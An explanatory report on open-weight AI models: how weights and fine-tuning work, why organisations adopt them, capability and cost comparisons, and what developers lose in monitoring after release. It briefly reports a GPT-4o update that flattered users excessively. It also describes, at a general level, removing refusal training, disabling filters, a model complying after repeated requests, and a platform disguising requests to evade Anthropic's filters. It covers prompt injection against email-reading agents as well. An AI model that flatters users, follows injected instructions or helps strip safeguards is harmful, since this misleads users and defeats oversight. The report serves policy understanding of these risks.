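# Open-Weight AI Models: Why They Are Adopted, and What Developers Lose When They Release the Weights

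## What does it mean to release a model's weights?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and change. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are closed. OpenAI and Anthropic keep them on machines they control, and the public sends questions to those machines. Organisations adopt open-weight models for their low cost, privacy and control, although the best closed models are somewhat stronger. Once a developer releases the weights, it can no longer see what people do with them, and users can train away the safeguards.

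### Weights, APIs and fine-tuning

A language model is a long calculation. It turns text into numbers, then multiplies and adds them in successive layers using a second, fixed set of numbers called the weights. The result is a probability for every fragment of text that could come next. The software picks a fragment, appends it and runs the calculation again. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines weights as the parameters that let a model process inputs and generate outputs. In training, a program starts with random weights and repeatedly adjusts each one slightly until the model's predictions fit the training text. The same weights produce both the model's ability to write a program and its tendency to decline a request for malware, with no separate line of code for either.

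Those numbers fit in an ordinary file. Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, and the download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), or a little over half a byte per weight. One consumer hard disk can store it. Running it at a useful speed is harder, because a computer must hold the weights in fast memory, and a model of this size needs many specialised chips. So anyone can download Kimi K3, but only people who own or can rent such hardware can use it. This barrier, which smaller models do not have, also applies to misuse. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a document from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, notes that running or altering the largest models at all takes substantial computing power and expertise.

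Most people use a model without downloading its weights. They reach it through a website or an API, an interface that lets software send requests to a model hosted by someone else. The host runs the model on its machines and sends back the answer, so it can log requests, block them, charge for them, or replace the model at any time. When a user downloads the weights, prompts go only to the machine where the user has put the weights, and the developer has no part in the exchange.

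When a model is available both as downloadable weights and through its developer's API, it matters whose API a customer is using. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computers. Publishing the weights would let other companies host the model and serve those customers. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tested the hacking skills of two Chinese open-weight models without using the developers' own services.

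Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. It works the same way as the original training (show an example, measure the error, adjust the weights), but the model can already use language, so fine-tuning needs only a small fraction of the data and computing. Bengio and colleagues list minority languages, legal drafting and medical note-taking as typical purposes. Some closed developers also sell fine-tuning through their APIs, in which case the customer supplies the examples and the altered copy stays on the developer's machines.

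Further training can substantially change what a model can do, as Z.ai's GLM-5.3 shows. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026), Z.ai made it solely by fine-tuning its predecessor, GLM-5.2, without changing the architecture. The score on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, rose from 24.4 to 54.4 percent. Z.ai started from weights that were already public, but it put in far more effort than a typical downloader could, using large numbers of simulated work environments, so this gain is at the high end of what fine-tuning can do.

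### Open-weight and open source

The Chinese company DeepSeek called its R1 model "fully open-source" when it released it in January 2025 (DeepSeek, 2025). The model's MIT licence, a standard software licence, lets anyone use, change and sell it. But OSAI Index's *DeepSeek R1*, an entry in a catalogue of what AI releases include, lists the training data as undocumented, apart from the claim that it totalled 14.8 trillion tokens (word fragments) of Chinese and English.

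Source code gives a programmer what they need to understand and rebuild a program. The equivalent for a model would have to include the training data and training code, which most developers keep private. Weights alone are closer to a compiled program, although fine-tuning makes them far easier to alter. Bengio and colleagues therefore prefer "open-weight" for most of the models that the press calls open source. They also point to licences such as those for Meta's Llama models, which impose restrictions that open-source software, as usually understood, does not have. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2, the predecessor of K3, falls in between. Willison describes it as the MIT licence with one added requirement, that any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than 20 million dollars in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K2".

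Openness is thus a matter of degree. Bengio and colleagues rank the options in seven levels, from least to most open. At the first level, outsiders cannot use the model at all (Google's Flamingo). At the second, they can use it only through one application (the image generator Midjourney). At the third, they can use it through an API (Claude 4), and at the fourth, they can also fine-tune it through the API (GPT-5). At the fifth, they can download the weights (Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1). The last two levels add the data and code, with restrictions on use at the sixth (the research model BLOOM) and no restrictions at the seventh.

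The top rungs matter a great deal for research, because scientists who want to know why a model behaves as it does would like to see what it learned from. The developer's control depends almost entirely on whether a release goes from the fourth rung to the fifth. Up to the fourth rung, the model runs only on machines that the developer controls or has chosen, but from the fifth rung up, the developer is just one of many holders of the file.

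### Which safeguards still work on a downloaded copy

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Developers of closed models use several at once, and a customer whose request is refused usually cannot tell which one was responsible. Someone who downloads a model's weights, however, gets only the safeguards stored in them.

| Safeguard | Where it sits | On a copy that someone else runs |
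|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | In the weights | Works at first, but the user can train it away |
| Input and output filters | Around the model | Work only if the user installs them and leaves them on |
| Usage monitoring | Around the model | The developer sees nothing; whoever hosts the copy can monitor it |
| Account bans | Around the model | No effect, since the copy needs no account with the developer |
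| Patches | In new weights or in the service around them | Work only if the user adopts them |
| Withdrawal of the model | Around the model | No effect on existing copies |

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests by further training it on examples of such requests and suitable refusals. It changes the weights, so every downloaded copy includes it. But it is weak protection once a user has the file. AISI describes it as often easy to reverse, because further training can also remove the refusals. In AISI's own tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, mostly in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), but it complied without any retraining when the testers asked again a few times.

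Filters are separate programs, often small AI models, that read the prompt before it reaches the main model or the answer before it reaches the user. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, consider this valuable but call such tools trivial to disable, since whoever runs the model decides which other programs run alongside it. Tse and colleagues agree that filters are easy to disable but still recommend publishing them. Although a determined attacker can quickly remove a filter, it can prevent accidents among other users, and it spares small companies the work of building their own.

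Monitoring catches misuse that a filter cannot, because some misuse is visible only across many requests that are not alarming individually. But it works only if the developer receives the requests. The same is true of account bans and the identity checks (called "know your customer" in banking) that keep banned users from opening new accounts.

Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases to show how patching and withdrawal differ between closed and open-weight models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version for every user, which it could do because the model ran on its servers. A few months later it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month by the time of their paper. If the same fault had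 appeared in that model, OpenAI could have published corrected weights and asked people to switch, but it could not have changed the copies they had already downloaded.

An API does not guarantee safety. Users get past the refusals of closed models with cleverly worded prompts, and Tse and colleagues point out that customers have also overridden safeguards through fine-tuning APIs. A cloud company that hosts an open-weight model can still apply external safeguards, such as filtering requests, watching for abuse and banning customers, as the original developer would. But each host decides for itself whether to do this, and users who dislike one host's rules can go to another or run the model themselves.

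### Why publication goes in one direction only

A developer that keeps a model behind an API can still publish the weights later, but it cannot undo the release once it has published them. Tse and colleagues call open-weight releases "one-directional" and count this among the defining features of managing their risks. Releases can't be undone because copies of a file are perfect, and a copy of a model needs nothing further from its developer to keep working.

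Takedown requests can remove a model's weights from a website, but not from the computers of people who have already downloaded them. Meta learned this early, when its LLaMA models leaked. *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), dated 24 February, presented a family of language models meant to help researchers who lacked large computers. Meta approved applicants case by case and had them agree to a noncommercial licence. About a week later, someone posted a link to the whole package on the forum 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which downloaders pass pieces of a file to each other, so there is no central server to shut down. Users also put copies on the code-sharing site GitHub and on Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, and Meta responded with takedown requests, as *Runaway LLaMA* (2023) recounts. CyberScoop reported at the time that the model was still easily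 available through a variety of torrents.

Bengio and colleagues judge that removing a model from the large platforms is a significant barrier for many casual malicious users, who will not go looking for a torrent. It does much less to stop motivated ones, and copies multiply quickly. Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5.3* (2026), the model's page on Hugging Face, shows about 410,000 downloads in a month, though the number of separate holders is lower because some people will have downloaded it more than once. The page also links to three fine-tuned versions and 37 "quantized" ones, which store the weights less precisely so that the model fits on smaller machines. All of these would remain if Z.ai's original were deleted.

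AISI lists this permanence among the benefits of open weights, because once a company has downloaded the model it builds a product on, no provider can change or discontinue that copy.

Developers have to take precautions before they release a model's weights. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot cut hacking data before releasing that model's weights. Z.ai, worried by how good GLM-5.3 had become at attacking software, announced the model in August 2026 but held the weights back for two weeks of testing with selected security partners. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) adds that Z.ai acknowledged it would be unable to control how people modify or use the model after publication. Moonshot also launched its model before releasing the weights. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1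 Pro Tech Blog* (2026), the company offered the model through its apps and API at once and promised the weights by 4 November. Until then, Kimi K3.1 Pro was in practice a closed model, and Moonshot could still have decided not to release the weights.

### From Llama to Kimi

Meta restricted LLaMA to approved researchers in February 2023, until the weights leaked, and officially released Llama 2 to the public later that year. DeepSeek published R1's weights and API on 20 January 2025, and the model performed comparably to OpenAI's o1 on a number of benchmarks. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Meta then introduced a closed model, Muse Spark, which Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) covered on 8 April 2026. Mark Zuckerberg promised that open models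 would join the same family, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). By then Chinese companies had become particularly important suppliers of open weights. SemiAnalysis dates the release of GLM-5.2's weights to 16 June 2026. Moonshot published Kimi K3 on 27 July, as Lv (2026) reported the next day in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and published its weights after a delay for testing. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro to paying customers in October, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed on 5 November that the weights were on Hugging Face.

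## Why do organisations choose open-weight models that are slightly weaker?

At the start of December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model, and it was about three months behind the closed models on a general index of ability. An organisation that adopts such a model accepts the lag in exchange for lower costs or more control. How worthwhile this is depends mostly on the kind of task, because both the lag and the savings vary widely between tasks.

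### How large is the gap?

Researchers usually measure the gap by how much earlier a closed model first scored at least as high as the open-weight model on the same tests. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before the comparison on 3 December. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

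The 93-day lag depends partly on when it is measured. It was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. Raschka's figures show that the lag at release has not steadily shrunk. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in July 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. Dborin, in *Prediction*, a post for the AI company Doubleword, had forecast that a frontier open model would arrive on 3 December 2026, the day of Raschka's comparison. Raschka counts only closed models that the public can use, and the labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

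In cybersecurity, the reported lags are longer. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, between GPT-5.4 (157, March 2026) and GPT-5.5 (162, April 2026). That put it six to seven months behind in October, though they warn that some scores come from only a few tests. In July, AISI had put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

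These two results are closer than they seem. AISI measured the time between the two models' releases. Epoch counted back from October, by which time GLM-5.3's weights had been public for about a month and a half. Without that extra time, Epoch's figure would be about five months.

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it only matched Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. AISI's later *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) finds that Moonshot's newest model did about as well as an Anthropic model from June 2026 on three new simulated networks, and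 concludes that the gap has "broadly held".

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government evaluator, also tested GLM-5.2 and found that it lagged less in cybersecurity than overall. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model level with GPT-5.2 overall, which puts it six months behind, and level with Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity, which puts it four months behind. Epoch AI found the opposite pattern. Its *Open-weight models*, a running list of its measurements, gives a general gap of four months in May 2026, smaller than its later figure for cybersecurity. So it is hard to say whether open-weight models lag more in cybersecurity than in other work.

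Closed models improve in jumps. AISI describes the gains made by two closed models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, as among the largest it has observed in cybersecurity. An open-weight model just below such a jump falls further behind in time every day, although its ability stays the same. The next open-weight release may reach the new level and cut the lag by months at once.

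The choice of test matters even more. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7, Opus 4.8 scored 60.7 and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0. Public scores tend to overstate ability because published questions can end up in a model's training data and developers can practise on them. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench CAISI found it significantly below the older Opus 4.6. Leaked questions may not explain the whole difference. Rewriting a program is a longer job than answering a multiple-choice question, and the leading models are all so close to full marks on GPQA that the test barely distinguishes them.

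*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, also found that open models were further behind on private benchmarks (8 to 10 months) than on public ones (4 to 6 months). It found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. Raschka's figure of 130 days for R1 does not fit that finding, which is a good reason to distrust any claim about the trend that relies on one index.

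Some reports give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look smaller. *State of Open Source AI*, a July 2026 report by Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, put it at 3 percent on average, but the gap is wide on some tests. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, where a model completes whole jobs by typing commands into a computer, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4 percent and the best open model 67.9, according to Carey, in *Mozilla Report*.

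The gap seems to widen further on real office work. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and building data tools, with about as much context as a new employee would get. Mantell and Stewart report that no model reliably met Epoch's standards. The best closed models did well on clearly defined tasks like coding and data analysis, but the open-weight models struggled even with those.

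A model that is only slightly weaker on short tasks can be much weaker on long ones. Suppose one model gets each step of a job right 99 percent of the time and another 97 percent, and that any mistake ruins the job. Over 20 steps, the first model succeeds 82 percent of the time and the second only 54 percent. Real models can notice and repair some mistakes, so the actual difference is probably smaller.

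### Price per token and price per task

Companies that host models charge by the token. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach many models through one interface, the average price in the summer of 2025, weighted by use, was $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones (Nagle and Yue, 2025, *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*).

Nagle and Yue attribute the price difference mainly to competition. The developer of a closed model sets its price everywhere, and all five services that sold Claude Sonnet 4 charged the same. Anyone can host an open-weight model without having paid to train it. As many as 19 companies offered the same open-weight model, so a host that charged much more than its computing costs would lose customers to the others.

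The strongest open-weight models are not always cheap, however. When Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October, Moonshot charged $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that this was the same price as the closed GPT-6.1 Sol and half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. Moonshot had not yet published the weights, so no other company could host the model for less. Other companies can now host it, but they need a great deal of hardware because it has 3 trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*).

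A price per token can also mislead, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same job. AISI priced a run of 100 million tokens on a simulated network, and compared the cost per task on short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

| What AISI compared | Closed model | Open-weight model | Closed price ÷ open price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-million-token run, Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | about $85 | about $46 | 1.8 |
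| One solved task, Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $15.17 | $6.12 | 2.5 |
| 100-million-token run, Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | about $85 | $1.19 | 71 |
| One solved task, Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | $12.50 | $0.28 | 45 |

Compared with Opus 4.6, GLM-5.2 saves more per task than per token, which suggests that it needed fewer tokens to reach the same result. Opus 4.5 costs 71 times as much as DeepSeek V4-Pro per token and 45 times as much per task ($12.50 against 28 cents), so V4-Pro probably used about 60 percent more tokens. Both inferences assume a similar mix of input and output in the two kinds of test.

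However, the per-task comparison leaves out the tasks that the open-weight model failed, and failed attempts also cost money. On the simulated company network, V4-Pro got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking even when it came out. The $1.19 therefore bought less progress than the $85. AISI also used the developers' advertised prices but ran the open-weight models elsewhere, so its real costs may have been different.

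### When does self-hosting pay?

An organisation that runs the model itself pays for machines instead of tokens. Suppose, for illustration, that a company rents eight GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, at $2 an hour each, and that together they can process 18 million tokens an hour. The rent is $16 an hour, so at full load a million tokens cost 16 ÷ 18, or about $0.89. But the rent is the same when the chips are idle. If the company uses only a tenth of their capacity, a million tokens cost about $8.90.

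Someone also has to install the model, update the software around it and fix problems. Suppose this takes one engineer, at $12,000 a month. The GPUs cost $11,680 a month (730 hours at $16 an hour), so the engineer roughly doubles the monthly cost.

| Load | Tokens per month | Cost per million tokens, GPUs only | With one engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13.1 billion | $0.89 | $1.80 |
| 50% | 6.6 billion | $1.78 | $3.60 |
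| 10% | 1.3 billion | $8.89 | $18.02 |

If an API charges $2 per million tokens, the company's own GPUs become cheaper once it uses more than 44 percent of their capacity, or more than 90 percent if the cost of the engineer is included. At $0.23, the average price Nagle and Yue found for open models, the API is always cheaper. To cover the cost of the GPUs alone, the company would have to process about 70 million tokens an hour, nearly four times what they can handle.

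Commercial hosts can charge so little because they serve many customers on the same machines. When one customer's staff go home, another customer's requests use the idle capacity. So an organisation that only wants to save money will usually do best to use an open-weight model through a host's API. Self-hosting makes financial sense when the work is heavy and steady, or when it can wait. For example, an archive with millions of old documents to sort could rent GPUs for a week and run them at full load day and night.

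Eight GPUs may also be too few. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, but eight of Nvidia's H200 chips have only about 1.13 terabytes of memory in total. To test GLM-5.2, CAISI rented H200s and the newer B200s and B300s, and used a version with less precise weights, which Z.ai itself seems to serve to customers. A company that buys its GPUs saves the rent but has to pay for electricity, cooling and repairs, and the chips may be out of date before the savings cover their purchase price.

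The number of tokens used per task also matters. If a self-hosted model needs 60 percent more tokens than a closed one for the same job, its cost of $0.89 per million tokens is equivalent to an API price of $1.42.

### What can an organisation do with its own copy?

Self-hosting often costs more than using an API, so many organisations that do it must have other reasons. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* lists cost among the drivers of adoption, along with data privacy, security, ownership of implementation decisions, and the ability to audit and modify a model.

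One reason is privacy. A hospital that wants summaries of patient records can run an open-weight model on a computer in its own building, so the records never leave it. With an API, it would have to send the records to another company and rely on a contract to protect them. CAISI took the same precaution when it tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's models. It downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers instead of sending test questions to the Chinese companies' APIs.

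The benefit depends on who runs the copy, because an organisation that uses someone else's host still sends its data to that host, whether the model is open or closed. Nagle and Yue describe two misconceptions among the organisations they spoke to. Some believed that open models would expose their data to competitors, and some believed that foreign operatives could intercept questions to a foreign-trained model even if it ran locally. A file of weights cannot send data anywhere, although the software that runs it might be able to.

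A local model can still leak data if someone tricks it. When a model works as an agent that reads email and documents, an attacker can hide instructions in a message, and the model may follow them. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 this way, publicly known attacks never worked. Against attacks that a program kept improving, the model resisted longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones. A company that wants an agent to handle its correspondence has to weigh this risk against the privacy of keeping the model in-house.

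Organisations also choose open-weight models because they can adapt them. An insurer with 50,000 claims that its staff sorted by hand could fine-tune a small open-weight model on them to sort new claims the same way. The insurer would keep both the examples and the finished model, and a small model that does one job well can be much cheaper to run than a large general-purpose one. With a closed developer's fine-tuning service, the developer decides which models a customer can alter and how. Leaders interviewed for McKinsey's *Open source in the age of AI* found open models particularly interesting when they needed full visibility while modifying a model for a specialised use.

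Some users, such as those on a ship or in a remote mine, can't rely on an API because they have no reliable internet connection. They can run a downloaded model offline, but usually on modest hardware, so the models available to them lag behind the best ones by more than Raschka's three months. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models from up to a year earlier.

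Organisations also value a model that does not change. A company may spend weeks adjusting and testing its prompts for one model. If the provider then replaces that model, the company has to repeat much of this work on the provider's schedule. With its own copy, the company can switch when it is ready or keep the old version for as long as it likes, but it then has to deal with the old version's faults itself.

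Customers who rely on a single provider are limited by its capacity. While Moonshot was turning away new subscribers to Kimi K3, they could not get the model anywhere else, but a week later the weights were public and other companies could offer it. A closed model is sometimes available from several cloud companies, but only from those the developer has chosen.

### How widely do organisations use open-weight models?

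Nobody can directly measure how widely open-weight models are used, because privately run copies don't send usage data to anyone. Download numbers are a poor substitute because some people download a model and never use it, and a single download may serve a company with thousands of employees.

The best public evidence on use comes from OpenRouter, where the share of open-weight models grew quickly. Between May and September 2025, closed models accounted for about 80 percent of the tokens and 96 percent of the revenue, according to Nagle and Yue. By late 2025, open-weight models had about a third of the tokens. In mid-2026 they had the majority, and the seven most used models all had open weights, according to NeuronFeed's summary of Mozilla's research. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (Tunguz) puts their share at 69.1 percent of the tokens that could be classified. Axios' *AI race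 splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) describes companies moving from premium models to cheaper Chinese ones even before Kimi K3 appeared in July.

Mozilla's announcement of the same report says that open models account for roughly a third of real-world AI usage and 4 percent of the revenue. The usage figure matches the one for late 2025, so it probably comes from the older data.

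OpenRouter handles only about 1 percent of the market for AI computing sold by the token. It exists so that developers can switch models easily, and Nagle told MIT Sloan that it attracts users who are more willing than most to try open models. Nagle and Yue's data also leave out subscriptions to chatbots such as ChatGPT, a large part of the AI economy, as well as everything organisations run on their own machines. The 69 percent is therefore best read as the share among developers who compare prices often.

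Open models' share of revenue is also smaller than their share of tokens. At the average prices of summer 2025, open models with 69 percent of tokens would earn only about 22 percent of revenue. With 20 percent of tokens, they would earn 3 percent, close to the 4 percent that Nagle and Yue observed. The small revenue share of open models in 2025 was therefore due partly to low use and partly to the low prices that made them attractive.

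Surveys cover some of the organisations that OpenRouter misses. In May 2026, the research firm SlashData worked with Mozilla to survey developers around the world. Among those adding AI functions to their applications, 79 percent used open models and 71 percent used closed ones. But only 51 percent of those who used open models ran them in production, meaning in a finished product or process, compared with 63 percent for closed models. The difference comes from large enterprises, where 57 percent of open-model users and 73 percent of closed-model users ran them in production. At small businesses, the rates were nearly equal, at 53 percent for open models and 54 percent for closed ones.

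This is a little surprising, since a large company can more easily afford the engineers and keep the machines busy. It also tends to have stricter rules about data, which should favour a private copy. But developers in the survey struggled with deployment, scaling and maintenance, all of which are harder in a system that thousands of people rely on. In an earlier McKinsey survey, 60 percent of decision makers reported that open-source AI cost less to implement than similar proprietary tools, but a sizeable minority did not.

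### Why do closed models keep so much of the market?

Nagle and Yue tried to measure how much customers give up by staying with closed models. They first compared each model's usage on OpenRouter in July 2025 with its price and benchmark scores. Open models got 63 to 88 percent less use than closed models with similar prices and scores, although the difference was not statistically significant in some versions of the calculation. For example, GPT-4.1 got far more use than the open model Qwen 235B, even though Qwen scored higher on a science test (75 percent against 67) and a programming test (52 against 46) and cost $0.18 per million tokens against $2.00.

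For each week of the summer, they then looked for an open model that was both cheaper than each closed model and better on a benchmark. When they found one, they calculated how much customers would have saved by switching. Average prices would have fallen by about 70 percent. They estimated the 2025 market for AI computing sold through APIs at $35.1 billion, and applied the reduction to that whole market to get their headline figure of $24.8 billion in missed savings.

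The $24.8 billion figure has two major limitations, both of which Nagle and Yue discuss. OpenRouter may not represent the rest of the market, and a model that scores higher on a benchmark may be worse at the customer's actual work. Customers could also have got part of the saving without open models, by moving from an old closed model to a newer, cheaper closed one. Nagle and Yue estimated that users of open models would have to pay only $350 million to $1.23 billion more if those models did not exist. The $24.8 billion is more useful as a measure of how much customers care about things other than price and benchmark scores.

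Quality on hard tasks is probably a large part of why some companies pay more for closed models. At AISI's prices, a company saves about $9 per task by choosing GLM-5.2 over Opus 4.6. An engineer who costs the company $100 an hour uses up that saving in under five and a half minutes. If GLM-5.2's work needs more extra checking or repair than that, Opus 4.6 is the better buy. The open-weight model is the better buy when the task is easy enough for both to get right, or when the company repeats it a million times and nobody checks the results one by one.

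Nathan Lambert makes a similar point in the newsletter Interconnects. Once an open model can do a task, the cost of that task falls steeply, but by then people are paying the best closed models to do new and more valuable tasks. On this view, open models can keep catching up for years without taking most of the revenue. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will gain ground mainly in repetitive automation, such as routine business processes.

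Organisations also pay for support when things go wrong. *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* (Shrivastava, 2026) reports Mozilla's view that businesses favour proprietary systems because open ones are harder to deploy, support and govern. A large provider also accepts some legal responsibility under its contract, while a company that downloads a model from Hugging Face gets no such protection. Nagle and Yue suggest that caution may also play a part, because a manager who picks a famous supplier is unlikely to be blamed if the project fails, as buyers of office computers used to say about IBM. Nagle and Yue could not separate these reasons in their data, so it is unclear how much of the market would switch to open models if they became easier to run.

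Many organisations use both open and closed models. In SlashData's survey, 79 percent of the developers used open models and 71 percent used closed ones, so at least half used both. Using both lets an organisation send each task to the cheapest model that can do it. At AISI's prices, a company with 100 tasks would pay about $700 if it gave the 90 routine ones to GLM-5.2 and the ten hardest to Opus 4.6, compared with $1,517 if it used Opus 4.6 for all of them.

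## What can a developer still see after the weights are released?

The provider of a closed model receives every request its customers send, so it can search them for misuse and act on what it finds. A developer that publishes its weights gets this information only from people who still use its own API. For everyone else it has only indirect evidence, such as download counts and internet scans. From these it can get a rough idea of how popular a model is, but it can learn very little about what people do with it.

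### How a closed provider catches misuse

In May 2026 an automatic filter at Anthropic blocked a request for Claude's help with a grant application. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the applicants wanted to study mutations that would help the chikungunya virus spread and evade the immune system. Mosquitoes carry the virus, and there is no licensed treatment for it. The applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute. This combination worried Anthropic enough to investigate further.

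The investigators found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude in countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The platform disguised where requests came from and used a "zero data retention" service, under which the provider does not keep prompts. But the platform's developers also used Claude for their own work through accounts not covered by that service, where they mentioned academic customers who were unhappy about the filters.

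Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and told government authorities and other affected AI companies. The operator returned within days, and later changed the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models. The bans did little to stop the platform, but Anthropic had learned that the research was going on and could warn others. The company does not claim that the scientists meant harm, and it withheld the names of the institutions and countries, so outsiders cannot judge how dangerous the work was.

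Most enforcement is more routine. Anthropic reports on its Transparency Hub that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. That figure covers every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries, so it is a poor measure of dangerous use. Users filed 398,000 appeals, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans. It also sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation. For 12,614 of those reports, it had matched a file to known abuse material.

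A provider can also use what it finds to repair its safeguards. Anthropic caught several groups using Claude to write software for rockets, drones and other weapons. It has since added filters for requests about powerful explosives and weapons development, and customers did not have to install anything.

### Who sees a request?

If someone asks a model to write 500 emails that look like they come from a bank, where the model runs determines who could notice.

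| | Developer's own API | Open-weight model at another company's host | Private machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the request | The developer | The host | Whoever runs the machine |
| Who can ban the user | The developer | The host, from its own service only | Nobody outside |
| What the model's developer learns | Everything the user sends | Nothing, unless the host passes it on | Nothing |

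On its own API, a developer can compare a request with everything else the account has sent. A request for phishing emails impersonating a bank may look like a training exercise until the developer sees that the same account asked for a copy of the bank's login page the day before. However, several people may share an account. Anthropic traced one account to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days.

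When another company hosts an open-weight model, that company can see what the developer would have seen. Tse and colleagues therefore expect usage monitoring and identity checks to move to platforms and to the businesses that deploy models. But each host sees only its own traffic. If a scammer orders 50 emails from each of ten hosts, none of them sees anything unusual.

When a model runs on a private machine, no record of a request exists unless the machine's owner keeps one. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which a government can run on classified computers with no outside connection. The government needs no relationship with OpenAI and has no usage policy to negotiate.

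In one of Anthropic's cases, a subscriber, probably a consultant in Bamako, used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards and can write a dossier on any phone number without a court order. Anthropic banned the account, which ended Claude's help with the programming. But the finished platform ran local models on private machines, so the ban did not affect it. Anthropic does not name those models, and their developers had no account to ban.

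### What can downloads, derivatives and scans tell a developer?

Download counts are easy to get but hard to interpret. They can understate use, because one download may serve a whole company, or greatly overstate it. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face, which counts every request for a model's files as a download. A company's automatic software test that fetches a small model 50 times a day therefore adds 50 downloads a day.

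This inflates the figures for small models in particular. In February 2026, six small models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all the models from six other developers combined, including OpenAI, Mistral and Moonshot. Downloads also correlate only weakly with the "likes" that users give models on Hugging Face. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found a correlation of 0.36, where 1 would mean identical rankings. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) used Hugging Face's internal records, which remove duplicate downloads and are more precise than the public counts.

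Lambert and Brand nevertheless found that downloads, derivatives and OpenRouter's usage data show the same broad trends, such as Chinese models overtaking American ones in the summer of 2025. Downloads are therefore reasonable evidence of which models are gaining ground, but they don't show what people use the models for.

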